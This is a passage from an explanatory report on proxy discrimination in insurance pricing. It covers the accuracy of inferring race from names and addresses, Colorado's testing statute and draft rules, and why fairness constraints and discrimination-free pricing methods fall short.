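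| Effect of living in the mostly Black area | True gap | One race per person | Weighted averages | Probability in a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Adds 60 to the price | 42 | 66 | 13.2 | 330 |
| Subtracts 30 from the price | 24 | −24 | −4.8 | −120 |

In the first row, assigning one race per person shrinks the estimated gap because 40% of the people labelled Black are white, and 40% of those labelled white are Black. The regression is correct because prices differ between areas only through race. In the other rows, all three methods mix the effect of area with that of race. The estimated gap can then grow or change sign, and the regression has the worst errors.

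Names usually carry some information, so real errors should be less extreme. But income also differs between areas and often affects price, so it can distort the result in the same way.

Xin and colleagues summarise earlier theory. Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out when single labels and weighted averages overstate or understate a gap, and found that the estimate depends heavily on the probability an auditor requires before assigning a race. Kallus and colleagues (2022) showed that an auditor generally cannot determine the exact size of a gap from names and addresses, only a range of possible values.

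Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 applicants, each of whom has a 50% chance of being Black, so about 50 are Black. The lender may have approved all 50 Black applicants and 20 of the others, or 20 Black applicants and all 50 others. The approval rate for Black applicants could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If each applicant instead had a 90% chance of being Black, the range would be only 67% to 78%. Better estimates of race narrow the range, but a larger sample with the same estimates does not.

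Narrowing the range further requires an assumption. BIRDiE, a method by McCartan and colleagues, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share other recorded characteristics. It can then use differences between people with different surnames to correct the estimate.

### A test with North Carolina voters

North Carolina's public voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race, so researchers can use it to check inferred race. Xin and colleagues selected 1,851,858 licensed drivers from 100 ZIP codes with many voters. They matched each driver to the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. All the premiums were for a driver with a clean record, good credit, minimum liability cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then used BIFSG to assign each driver the most likely race.

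BIFSG labelled about 81% of voters correctly. But it labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, almost a third, as white, and more than a fifth of the people it labelled Black were white.

These errors turn each group's measured average into a mixture:

measured average for label j = Σ n(k→j) × β(k) / n(j)

Here β(k) is the true average for race k, n(k→j) is the number of people of race k who receive label j, and n(j) is the total number with that label. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' on average. If the labelling errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race, people labelled Black would have paid an average of $2.08 more than the true white average. People labelled white would have paid $0.37 more than the true white average, because many of them were Black, so the measured gap would have been $1.71.

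The measured gap was $3.42. The table compares monthly gaps relative to white voters before and after the researchers controlled for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Inferred race | Self-reported race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |
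| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |

Using inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% before the controls and by 31% after them. It understated the gaps for Asian and Hispanic voters before the controls, but estimated them almost correctly afterwards.

The gap for Black voters grew because the labelling errors varied by location. BIFSG tends to assign people the race that is common where they live. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the state average, BIFSG labelled about 122 more people as Black. (The paper's formula defines this error with the opposite sign, but its totals fit only this direction.) BIFSG therefore tended to miss Black voters in mostly white areas and to label white voters in mostly Black areas as Black. Labelling errors remained correlated with premiums even after the researchers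 accounted for each ZIP code's racial makeup and income.

The researchers also proved that mixing shrinks the differences between groups if the errors in each direction balance. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters white and only 82,036 white voters Black. The proof therefore does not strictly apply here, although mixing alone did shrink every difference.

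This is strong evidence that using inferred race can distort an audit's results, but the size of the distortion may differ elsewhere. Premiums in the study varied only with ZIP code, age and sex. Real insurers also use driving records and often credit history, so location probably explains less of the variation in their prices.

Inferred race has also produced errors in both directions in studies of lending. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which it overstated disparities and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. US regulators nevertheless used inferred race in several car-loan cases. In 2013 they ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million, and Republican staff in Congress later called the method "junk science".

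### Colorado's statute and draft test

Colorado has gone further than other states in trying to make insurers run such tests themselves. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) covers insurers' use of outside data and models based on them. The bill treats this use as unfair discrimination if the data correlate with a protected trait and the result is disproportionately negative for the protected group, to a degree that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". The last condition allows for the actuarial defence, but the statute doesn't define how much correlation is reasonable.

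The statute requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for testing, but it does not require insurers to ask customers for their race. Documents that insurers submit under those rules, including failed tests, are confidential and cannot be used as evidence in private lawsuits.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a draft regulation published in September 2023, would have required life insurers to test their underwriting every year. An insurer would use BIFSG to estimate whether each applicant was Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white. It would then use a regression to compare approval rates, and could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.

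An insurer would pass if the gap between a group's approval rate and that of white applicants was smaller than 5 percentage points or was not statistically significant (a p-value of 0.05 or more). A similar test would compare premiums per $1,000 of cover, with a threshold of 5% of the average premium.

If a gap exceeded both limits, the insurer would have to look for the variables responsible. It would model its decisions using all its variables, then run a coefficient-shift test on that model with inferred race. If the weight on any outside variable changed, however slightly, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer would have to remedy the problem. Like Huang and Hooker's test of quotes, this test would not show whether a variable predicted losses partly through race.

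Errors in inferred race could change the result in either direction. If mixing shrank the gaps as much as it did in North Carolina, a true difference of 7 percentage points in approval rates would appear as 4.5, and the insurer would pass. If errors linked to location instead inflated a difference of 4 points by 29%, it would appear as 5.2, and the insurer would have to test its variables.

### Insurers' objections and the replies

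The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the draft's aim but questioned its method. It warned that results could depend on which census an insurer used and on whether it assigned each person a single race or used probabilities. It also objected that p-values depend on sample size. The draft's 5-point threshold would keep a large insurer from failing over a trivial gap, but it would not help detect a serious gap at an insurer with too few applicants.

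The Academy's objection to the variable test is the strongest. Adding a variable to a regression usually changes the other weights at least slightly, so an insurer that reached this stage would almost certainly fail. The Division could fix this by setting a tolerance, as Huang and Hooker did with their 10% threshold.

The Academy also asked why insurers could not control for health history when comparing approval rates. Life insurers have an obvious reason to consider health, and without this control, a gap could reflect differences in illness. The draft's later variable test included medical information, but it checked only whether the weights on an insurer's outside variables changed. If they did, the insurer would fail that stage, even if illness explained the whole gap.

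Other critics object to BIFSG itself. *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Klarkowski, 2025), a paper for the insurers' trade body NAMIC, calls it a "myth" that the method is useful for detecting bias. Gen Re's *Algorithmic Accountability and Proxy Discrimination in Life Insurance* notes that BIFSG misclassifies some people and that Colorado's population differs from the national population. Gen Re, a reinsurer, prefers general principles to fixed rules.

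Supporters of testing reply that insurers may not know what their models do. Jason Lapham, an official at Colorado's insurance regulator, said in Government Technology's *Colorado Aims to Prevent AI-Driven Discrimination in Insurance* that nontraditional data in very complicated models could have unintended discriminatory effects. Even an imperfect test could reveal problems that nobody would otherwise look for. This argument supports using inferred race to choose which models to examine more closely, as Xin and colleagues recommend, but not to decide that a variable is unlawful.

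Washington, D.C.'s insurance department used inferred race in a study of car insurance and found that Black drivers paid 1.46 times as much as white drivers on average (DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, 2024). The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies called the methodology flawed and said that insurers do not use race to set prices. Errors in the inferred race are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, but its exact size is uncertain.

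In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) proposed a test for Colorado. According to Xin and colleagues, it would let insurers choose between several methods of inferring race and give them more freedom over outcomes and controls. It would also control for the model's score, so it would detect only gaps that the score did not explain. This is a serious weakness, because controlling for a score that relies on a proxy can hide the proxy's effect.

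The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the flexibility of the ACLI draft but doubted that every insurer would have enough applications in Colorado for a meaningful result. In a second letter, the Academy (2024) added that premiums are a poor outcome to test because many factors outside the models affect them. Those factors make it harder to attribute a difference in premiums to a particular model, but customers still pay the difference regardless of its cause.

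### Governance rules without a test

While the testing rules stalled, Colorado expanded its other requirements. Regulation 10-1-1 had applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state's Division of Insurance extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. Companies that use outside data must put their board or a board committee in charge of oversight, keep an inventory of data and models, monitor the models' performance and give customers enough information to respond to an adverse decision. They must also submit an annual report of up to ten pages, in which an officer confirms compliance or the company explains how it will correct any failures.

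The regulation requires insurers to correct unfair racial discrimination that they detect through tests the Colorado Division of Insurance has established, but the Division has not established any. In October 2024, it first waived the requirement to describe test results. The Division extended the waiver to life insurers' reports for December 2025 in its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), under which later reports should include the results.

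The Division dropped that deadline when it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts testing rules for each type of insurance. Five years after the statute, insurers must therefore report how they manage the risk of discrimination, but they don't have to report whether their models discriminate.

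### Other ways to obtain the data

Insurers could ask customers to state their race voluntarily. This avoids the errors that come from inferring race from names and addresses, but people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an insurer approves 80 of 100 Black applicants and asks for their race after the decision. If all the approved applicants answer but only half of the rejected ones do, the approval rate appears to be 89%. Asking before the decision would reduce this problem, but applicants might fear that the insurer would use the answer against them.

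A trusted third party could hold customers' answers about race instead. The insurer would send it customers' identities and prices, and the third party would add each customer's race and return only the average price for each group. Xin and colleagues cite UK government work that supports this approach. The insurer couldn't use an individual's race in pricing, but customers would still have to disclose it. Averages for very small groups could reveal an individual's race, so the third party might have to withhold them.

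Linking customers to official records does not require them to answer a new question. The North Carolina study shows that this is possible, and the FTC used Social Security records in its study of credit scores. But many states' voter files do not include race, and no voter file covers everyone, partly because noncitizens generally cannot register to vote. Two people with the same name may also be hard to tell apart.

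Combining these methods would probably work best. A third party could use self-reported race where it exists and official records for other customers. It could then measure BIFSG's errors on the people whose race is known before applying it to the rest, but it would still need to check whether the two groups were similar.

### Doctors' names and patients' disabilities

Name-based methods are less suited to doctors because the racial makeup of doctors differs from that of the general population. Suppose that 50% of people with a certain surname are white, 40% are Black and 10% are Asian. Suppose also that white people are as common among doctors as in the general population, Black people half as common and Asian people three times as common. The figures for doctors with that surname could then be closer to 50%, 20% and 30%. A standard census table would overestimate how many of these doctors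 are Black and underestimate how many are Asian.

Addresses can make the errors worse. A Black doctor who lives in a wealthy, mostly white suburb may be classified as white. If the insurer has only the address of the practice, the estimate may match the race of the doctor's patients more closely than the doctor's own.

Among foreign-trained doctors, some Indian or Nigerian surnames may identify race quite accurately, but others may be too rare to appear in US surname tables. A Filipino doctor with a Spanish surname may appear to be Hispanic. The racial categories also group doctors who trained in India with US-trained doctors of Chinese descent, although British complaint rates differ by country of training. An insurer or regulator can test for differences by country of training using the medical school on the doctor's record, without inferring anything.

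BIRDiE may also fail for doctors, because patients know their doctor's name. If patients complain more readily about doctors with foreign-sounding names, surnames affect complaints even among doctors of the same race in the same area. Licensing bodies could avoid these problems by asking doctors for their race and acting as the trusted third party.

Names and addresses cannot reveal who is disabled, because surnames are almost unrelated to disability and local rates do not differ enough to identify individuals. If 13% of people in a country are disabled and the highest rate in any area is 20%, a method that assigns each person the most likely status will label everyone as not disabled.

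When legislators were considering Colorado's bill, the Colorado Cross Disability Coalition (2021) objected that legislators had removed disability from it. The final statute protects disability, but the draft test measures only race and ethnicity, and the governance regulation covers only race.

To test for bias against disabled patients, an auditor would need self-reports, disability benefit records or medical diagnoses. Benefit records omit disabled people who do not claim or qualify, and a diagnosis does not show how much a condition limits someone's life. Diagnoses are also common inputs to risk scores. If an auditor defined disability by the same diagnoses that a model used, adding a disability variable to the model might change nothing, even if its score depended heavily on disability.

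## Why fairness constraints fail when written into a model

An insurer with reliable data on a protected trait can try to build fairness into its model instead of only testing for bias afterwards. A fairness constraint is a mathematical condition on a model's outputs, such as equal average prices for two groups. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* explains that developers can enforce one by altering the training data, penalising violations during training or adjusting the finished predictions. Each common constraint rules out one pattern in the prices, but proxy discrimination can occur without that pattern.

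### Equal prices for equal features

The simplest fairness constraint requires customers with the same permitted features to pay the same price. Every unaware price meets it, because the model uses only those features. In the version of the two-district example where location does not affect cost, the unaware prices are 120 and 180. These prices meet the constraint because customers in the same district pay the same, even though the whole gap between the districts is a proxy effect.

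A stricter constraint requires similar prices for similar customers:

|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here π is the price, d measures how much two customers' features differ, and L limits how much the price may change per unit of d. This prevents sudden jumps in price, whether they reflect risk or the trait. A limit tight enough to shrink a proxy effect would also shrink price differences that reflect genuine differences in cost.

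Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's price would stay the same if their trait were different. Whether a price meets this requirement depends on what else would change with the trait. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* tests for it by comparing the prices of men and women with similar features. An unaware price, which does not use sex, will almost always pass this test. On 100,000 car policies, the median difference was about 20 for a price that used sex, 1.1 for the unaware price and 1.3 for the discrimination-free price, which is meant to remove proxy effects. The test therefore detects direct use of sex but does not distinguish a price with proxy effects from one without them.

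### Equal group averages

Demographic parity requires two groups to pay the same on average. If D is 1 for people with the trait and 0 for everyone else, then

E[π | D = 1] = E[π | D = 0]

A constraint that requires equal average prices leaves the insurer free to choose which members of a group benefit. Suppose people without the trait pay $150 on average. Of 1,000 people with the trait, 800 also pay $150, but the model overcharges the other 200, who pay $400. The insurer could meet the constraint by lowering those 200 prices to $150. It could also keep overcharging those 200 people and give the other 800 a discount of $62.50 each.

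Some methods prevent this by keeping customers in order of risk within each group. Côté and colleagues estimate each customer's cost, including the effect of credit score, and use it to rank customers within their credit group. They then charge each customer the price at that rank in a blend of the two groups' price distributions. The table shows their results for Québec car insurance, in dollars a year. The last column gives their measure of proxy effects, which compares how far each price departs from the discrimination-free price in the two groups.

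| Price | Gap between credit groups | Difference in departures from the discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|
| Uses credit score to predict cost | 116.9 | 67.1 |
| Unaware | 62.7 | 12.8 |
| Discrimination-free | 49.9 | 0 |
| Equalised, using credit score | 0.9 | 50.2 |
| Closest to the equalised price without using credit score | 49.8 | 10.1 |

The equalised price almost closed the gap, but only by using each customer's credit score, which a ban on the trait would forbid. The best approximation without credit scores left almost the same gap as the discrimination-free price. By the researchers' own measure, the equalised price was also about four times as far from being discrimination-free as the unaware price was.

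If average premiums are made equal across groups, some drivers must pay more than their expected cost to fund discounts for others. In the same data, drivers with at least 30 years' experience, property insurance and new-value cover would pay about $31 more than their expected cost of $185. Drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance would pay about $111 less than their expected cost of $538. Côté and colleagues suggest that a public scheme could avoid the surcharges by paying for the discounts, while everyone else paid their expected cost. But the averages would then no longer be equal, and by their figures people with low credit scores would still pay roughly $44 more on average.

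Demographic parity may also discourage firms from improving their models. Huang and Hooker cite two studies in which firms that expected a parity requirement invested less in accuracy where better models would have mattered most.

### Accepted risk factors

A regulator can relax demographic parity by requiring equal averages only among customers who share certain accepted risk factors. This is called conditional demographic parity. If Xₚ stands for those factors, then

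E[π | Xₚ, D = 1] = E[π | Xₚ, D = 0]

Any bias in the accepted factors then passes into the price. Suppose two groups of drivers are the same size, and one in five drivers in each group speeds regularly. Speeders cost the insurer $600 a year and other drivers $100, so both groups cost $200 per driver on average. Police ticket every speeder in one group, half the speeders in the other, and no one else. An insurer that knows only who has a ticket charges ticketed drivers $600 and everyone else about $129.

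Everyone with the same record pays the same, so the price meets the constraint if tickets are an accepted factor. But the heavily policed group pays about $224 on average, and the other group pays about $176.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* also requires that an accepted factor not act as a proxy for the trait. This would exclude the ticket record, but it makes the constraint circular, because the regulator must find the proxies before applying a rule meant to control them. If the regulator instead accepts every permitted feature, the constraint requires only that people with the same features pay the same price.

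### Equal error rates

Many risk scores lead to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refuse a loan or investigate a doctor. Fairness constraints on these decisions usually compare error rates between groups. When the groups have different loss rates, no useful model can meet all of the reasonable-looking constraints unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another will have a loss. In both groups, 60% of the people the model flags have losses, and the model catches 60% of all losses.

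| | Group with 20% losses | Group with 40% losses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with losses | 200 | 400 |
| Losses the model catches | 120 | 240 |
| People the model flags | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged people without losses | 80 | 160 |
| All people without losses | 800 | 600 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 26.7% |

A person who will not have a loss is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the second group. Better programming can't remove this difference while the other two rates stay equal. If p is a group's loss rate, s is the share of flagged people who have losses, and c is the share of losses the model catches, then

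false-alarm rate = c × (1 − s)/s × p/(1 − p)

With s and c equal in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, at 0.25 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. To reduce false alarms in the second group to 10% and keep 60% of its flags correct, the model could flag only 150 people. It would catch 90 of the 400 losses, or 22.5%. Huang and Hooker cite earlier proofs of such conflicts and conclude that choosing a criterion is also a choice of values.

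A model can fail the false-alarm test without any proxy discrimination. Suppose a single feature determines risk. In both groups, 60% of people with the feature have a loss, and 10% of those without it do. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second have the feature, the loss rates are again 20% and 40%. A model that flags everyone with the feature has a false-alarm rate of 10% in the first group and 40% in the second. The trait adds nothing to the prediction once the feature is known. To equalise the false-alarm rates, the developer would have to treat people with the same risk differently according to their group.

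Equal error rates can also hide unfairness when the target is flawed, as the study of patient costs showed for calibration. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 doctors, of whom 100 give poor care and receive complaints. In the second group, another 100 doctors receive unfounded complaints. A model flags 60% of the doctors with complaints and 10% of those without in both groups, so its recorded error rates are equal. But among the 900 good doctors in the second group, it flags 60 who received unfounded complaints and 80 others, a false-alarm rate of 15.6%, compared with 10% in the first group. Tuning the model against the complaint records would not reveal this difference.

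For insurance prices, the corresponding constraint compares people who had the same actual losses. Most customers make no claim in a given year, so almost everyone would fall into a single category, and the constraint would come close to requiring the same average price for every group.

### Rules with too narrow a scope

A fairness constraint that holds for an insurer's current customers may fail for the people who apply next. Suppose low-mileage drivers pay $100 and high-mileage drivers pay $200. If half of the customers with a protected trait and half of those without it drive high mileages, both groups pay $150 on average. If 70% of new applicants with the trait drive high mileages, compared with half of other applicants, the averages become $170 and $150. The insurer could also equalize its customers' average prices by rejecting applicants, since a constraint that covers only customers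 ignores the people the insurer turned away.

A price can also treat each trait equally and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of traits. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size.

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black customers | $200 | $100 | $150 |
| White customers | $100 | $200 | $150 |
| Average | $150 | $150 | $150 |

Separate checks for race and sex would show no disparity, although Black women pay twice as much as Black men. Côté and colleagues give the example of single mothers, whom a comparison of men and women could miss. An insurer could add a constraint for every combination, but five racial groups, two sexes and disability status already make 20 groups, and some would be too small for reliable estimates.

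Competition can also cancel the effect of a fairness rule. In the two-district example, if only one insurer adopts the discrimination-free prices, it attracts everyone in B, while a competitor charging the unaware prices attracts everyone in A. The first insurer now has customers only in B, where 80% of people have the trait, so its recalculated discrimination-free price is 230. The same formula gives 120 for the competitor, which has customers only in A. Both insurers now meet the rule exactly, but everyone pays what they would have paid if neither had adopted it.

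A regulator could prescribe the same weights for the whole market. It would then have to compensate insurers that attracted costlier customers, as Ireland's risk equalisation scheme does in private health insurance. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* notes that fairness across the Irish market depends on that scheme working.

Adjusted prices can also change which customers a company attracts. In the same paper's tests, prices from regressions with fairness adjustments tended to attract lower-risk customers than the unaware price did, while prices from the more flexible machine-learning models tended to attract higher-risk ones. Insurers may also adjust the price after estimating cost, for example by charging more to customers who seem unlikely to leave. Huang and Hooker cite research showing that such adjustments and customers' responses to prices can undo a constraint on the cost model.

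### What the discrimination-free price requires

The discrimination-free price targets proxy effects directly, so it avoids many of these problems. The insurer needs trait data for at least some past customers, but not for new ones.

Calculating a discrimination-free price also requires data on customers with and without the trait at every combination of features, a condition called overlap. Suppose everyone in a third district has the trait and costs 240 on average. The insurer has no data on what people without the trait would cost there, so it cannot check the model's estimate. With equal weights, the discrimination-free price is 190 if that estimate is 140, and 220 if it is 200. With hundreds of features, many combinations will contain only one group or nobody, so the price depends heavily on the model's estimates for the missing groups.

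Prices set by the formula may also bring in too little or too much money. Suppose the trait adds 100 to cost in district A and 200 in district B. The unaware prices become 120 and 310, or 215 on average, which covers the claims. The discrimination-free prices are 150 and 250, or 200 on average, so the insurer would be 15 short per customer. Côté and colleagues multiply every price by a constant to restore the total. In this example, that would raise the discrimination-free prices to about 161 and 269.

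The method does not guarantee equal averages, and in the Québec data it reduced the gap between credit groups by only about a fifth. It also doesn't correct biased features or a biased target. In the speeding-ticket example, it would lower the price for drivers without a ticket only from $129 to $128, because nearly all of the gap comes from which drivers the police ticket. Côté and colleagues also assume that the insurer's customers are not a skewed sample.

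### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can often find several models that predict losses about equally well but treat groups differently. For example, two features may carry much the same information about losses, while only one is closely linked to race. To search for a less discriminatory alternative, the developer trains many models with different features and settings, discards those that lose too much accuracy, and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. The acceptable loss of accuracy is a matter of judgement, and Upstart and its monitor could not agree on it.

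*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* automates a search of this kind, with sex as the protected trait. It starts from two models. The first removes from each feature the part that sex predicts. The second learns from the average of each customer's actual claims and an estimate of what a similar customer of the opposite sex would have claimed. A neural network combines the two models' predictions, and a search algorithm produces many versions of it, keeping those that no other version beats on every goal. The researchers then chose one version by weighting accuracy, equal averages for men and women, and similar prices for similar customers at 30% each, and equal prices between similar men and women at 10%.

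| Price | Prediction error | Ratio of average prices between the sexes (1 is equal) | Price change between similar customers (lower is smoother) | Median difference between similar men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 459.10 | 0.743 | 1,398 | −19.96 |
| Unaware | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1,400 | 1.14 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1,363 | 1.25 |
| Features adjusted for sex | 465.78 | 0.946 | 1,391 | −6.17 |
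| Claims adjusted for sex | 462.90 | 0.886 | 1,316 | 0.10 |
| Compromise | 462.71 | 0.936 | 1,272 | −1.04 |

Compared with the unaware price, the compromise brought the averages closer together and raised the prediction error by less than 0.1%. Differences this small are probably estimation error. In theory, no price that uses only permitted features can have a smaller squared error than the unaware price, yet the discrimination-free price's error was smaller by about three times the compromise's increase.

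The compromise produced less equal averages than the model that adjusted the features, and treated similar men and women less equally than the model that adjusted the claims. Different weights would have produced a different price. More importantly, none of the four goals measures proxy discrimination. A search that rewards equal averages could choose the flat price of 180 from the earlier example, in which a proxy effect exactly cancels a real difference in cost.

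The formula for adjusting a feature subtracts the average for the customer's own sex, so an insurer would apparently need to know each new customer's sex, even though the researchers describe their final prices as free of the influence of sex.

When developers search many models, the one they choose can also look fairer than it is by luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1 point. The best model will appear to have a gap of only about 2.5 points. The developer therefore has to check the chosen model on data not used in the search.

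The legal objection is that the developer uses race to choose the model, so race affects who gets a loan even if race isn't an input to the model. In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A lender that rejects an accurate model because of a racial gap does something similar.

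The same judgment supports the best reply. The Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. New Haven's candidates had already taken the exam and could expect promotions based on the results. Loan applicants have no comparable claim to a model that the lender has not yet adopted.

This reply is strongest when the developer uses race only to compare finished models, and weaker when the training process penalises racial gaps. It fails if the final price depends on the customer's own race. Replacing a model already in use is also riskier, because some applicants would lose approvals they would otherwise have received. A milder form of the objection applies to the discrimination-free price, since the insurer must train on the trait. Its defenders can answer that the method uses the trait only to remove its influence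 and does not aim for a particular result for any group.

### Prices insensitive to the trait

Miao and Pesenti make the price insensitive to small changes in the distribution of the trait. They also require the expected cost at each combination of permitted features to stay the same, so that no group of customers subsidises another.

This second condition prevents the method from removing proxy effects in the most basic case, where an insurer charges expected cost. The insurer starts from the unaware price, and the condition keeps the price there, so the two districts would still pay 120 and 230. The researchers show that their problem has no solution in a simple linear model with this pricing rule.

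The method can change prices when the insurer charges more than expected cost, for example to cover rare, very large losses. In the researchers' example, men cost more than women with the same features. For customers with the riskiest features, the adjusted price was higher than either men or women would have paid if the insurer had used sex directly.

The result can also depend on how the insurer codes the trait, because the formula multiplies the trait's value by its effect on the price. Suppose half the people with certain features are women. If the insurer codes women as −1 and men as 1, the trait's average value in this group is zero, and the expected-cost price in a linear model already counts as insensitive. If it codes them as 0 and 1, the average is one half and the same price fails the test.

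An exact solution may not exist when there are several protected traits, so the researchers also tested a compromise. They leave indirect discrimination to future research, so their method is better seen as a way to control how sensitive the price is to the trait than as a remedy for proxies.

### Transfers between price classes

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, leave the estimates of individual cost alone and adjust the price list. The insurer starts with a benchmark price for each customer's risk and sorts customers into classes that each pay a single price. It then charges some classes more and gives others rebates, so that the surcharges and rebates cancel out overall.

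Using fewer classes makes it harder to infer a customer's protected group from their class, but it also changes how much each group pays. The researchers show this with an invented portfolio of eight benchmark prices from 88 to 116. Its three protected groups are equal in size and have average benchmark prices of 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a customer's price and their benchmark. Full compensation means each group pays its average benchmark price.

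| Number of classes | Difference in group makeup between classes | Average effect on the cheapest group | Average effect on the costliest group | Typical error before transfers | Typical error with full compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.107 | +0.20 | −0.23 | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.094 | +0.47 | −0.49 | 2.90 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 0.067 | +1.07 | −1.12 | 4.36 | Impossible |

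As the classes became more alike, the cheapest group paid more and the costliest group paid less. Transfers could reverse this for three or four classes, but they made individual prices slightly less accurate.

With two classes, full compensation is impossible. The cheaper class contains 69% of the cheapest group and 57% of the middle group. Their average costs differ by 2.76, so the class prices would have to differ by 2.76 / 0.12 = 23. The same calculation for the middle and costliest groups gives 19.1, and one pair of prices cannot satisfy both. Hansen and colleagues also prove that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large even when the difference in group makeup stays fixed, so a regulator that limits only that difference cannot know how much accuracy compensation would sacrifice.

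The result also depends on each group's share of the population. When the researchers changed the three groups' shares from a third each to 50%, 30% and 20%, full compensation was no longer possible with four classes. The insurer could still treat the groups equally, but each group would pay on average about 0.06 more than its benchmark.

The method's most serious limitation is that it accepts the benchmark price as correct. In the researchers' example, the benchmark does not depend on the protected group once risk is known. If the benchmark included the trait's own effect on cost, full compensation could make proxy discrimination worse. In the two-district example, people with the trait cost 240 on average and everyone else costs 110. To make each group pay its own average cost through district prices alone, the insurer would have to charge about 67 in A and 283 in B, nearly doubling the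 price gap between the districts from 110 to 217.

The classes also depend on customers' true risk types, which an insurer cannot fully observe. Hansen and colleagues therefore present their results as a theoretical benchmark, not a price list an insurer could use today.
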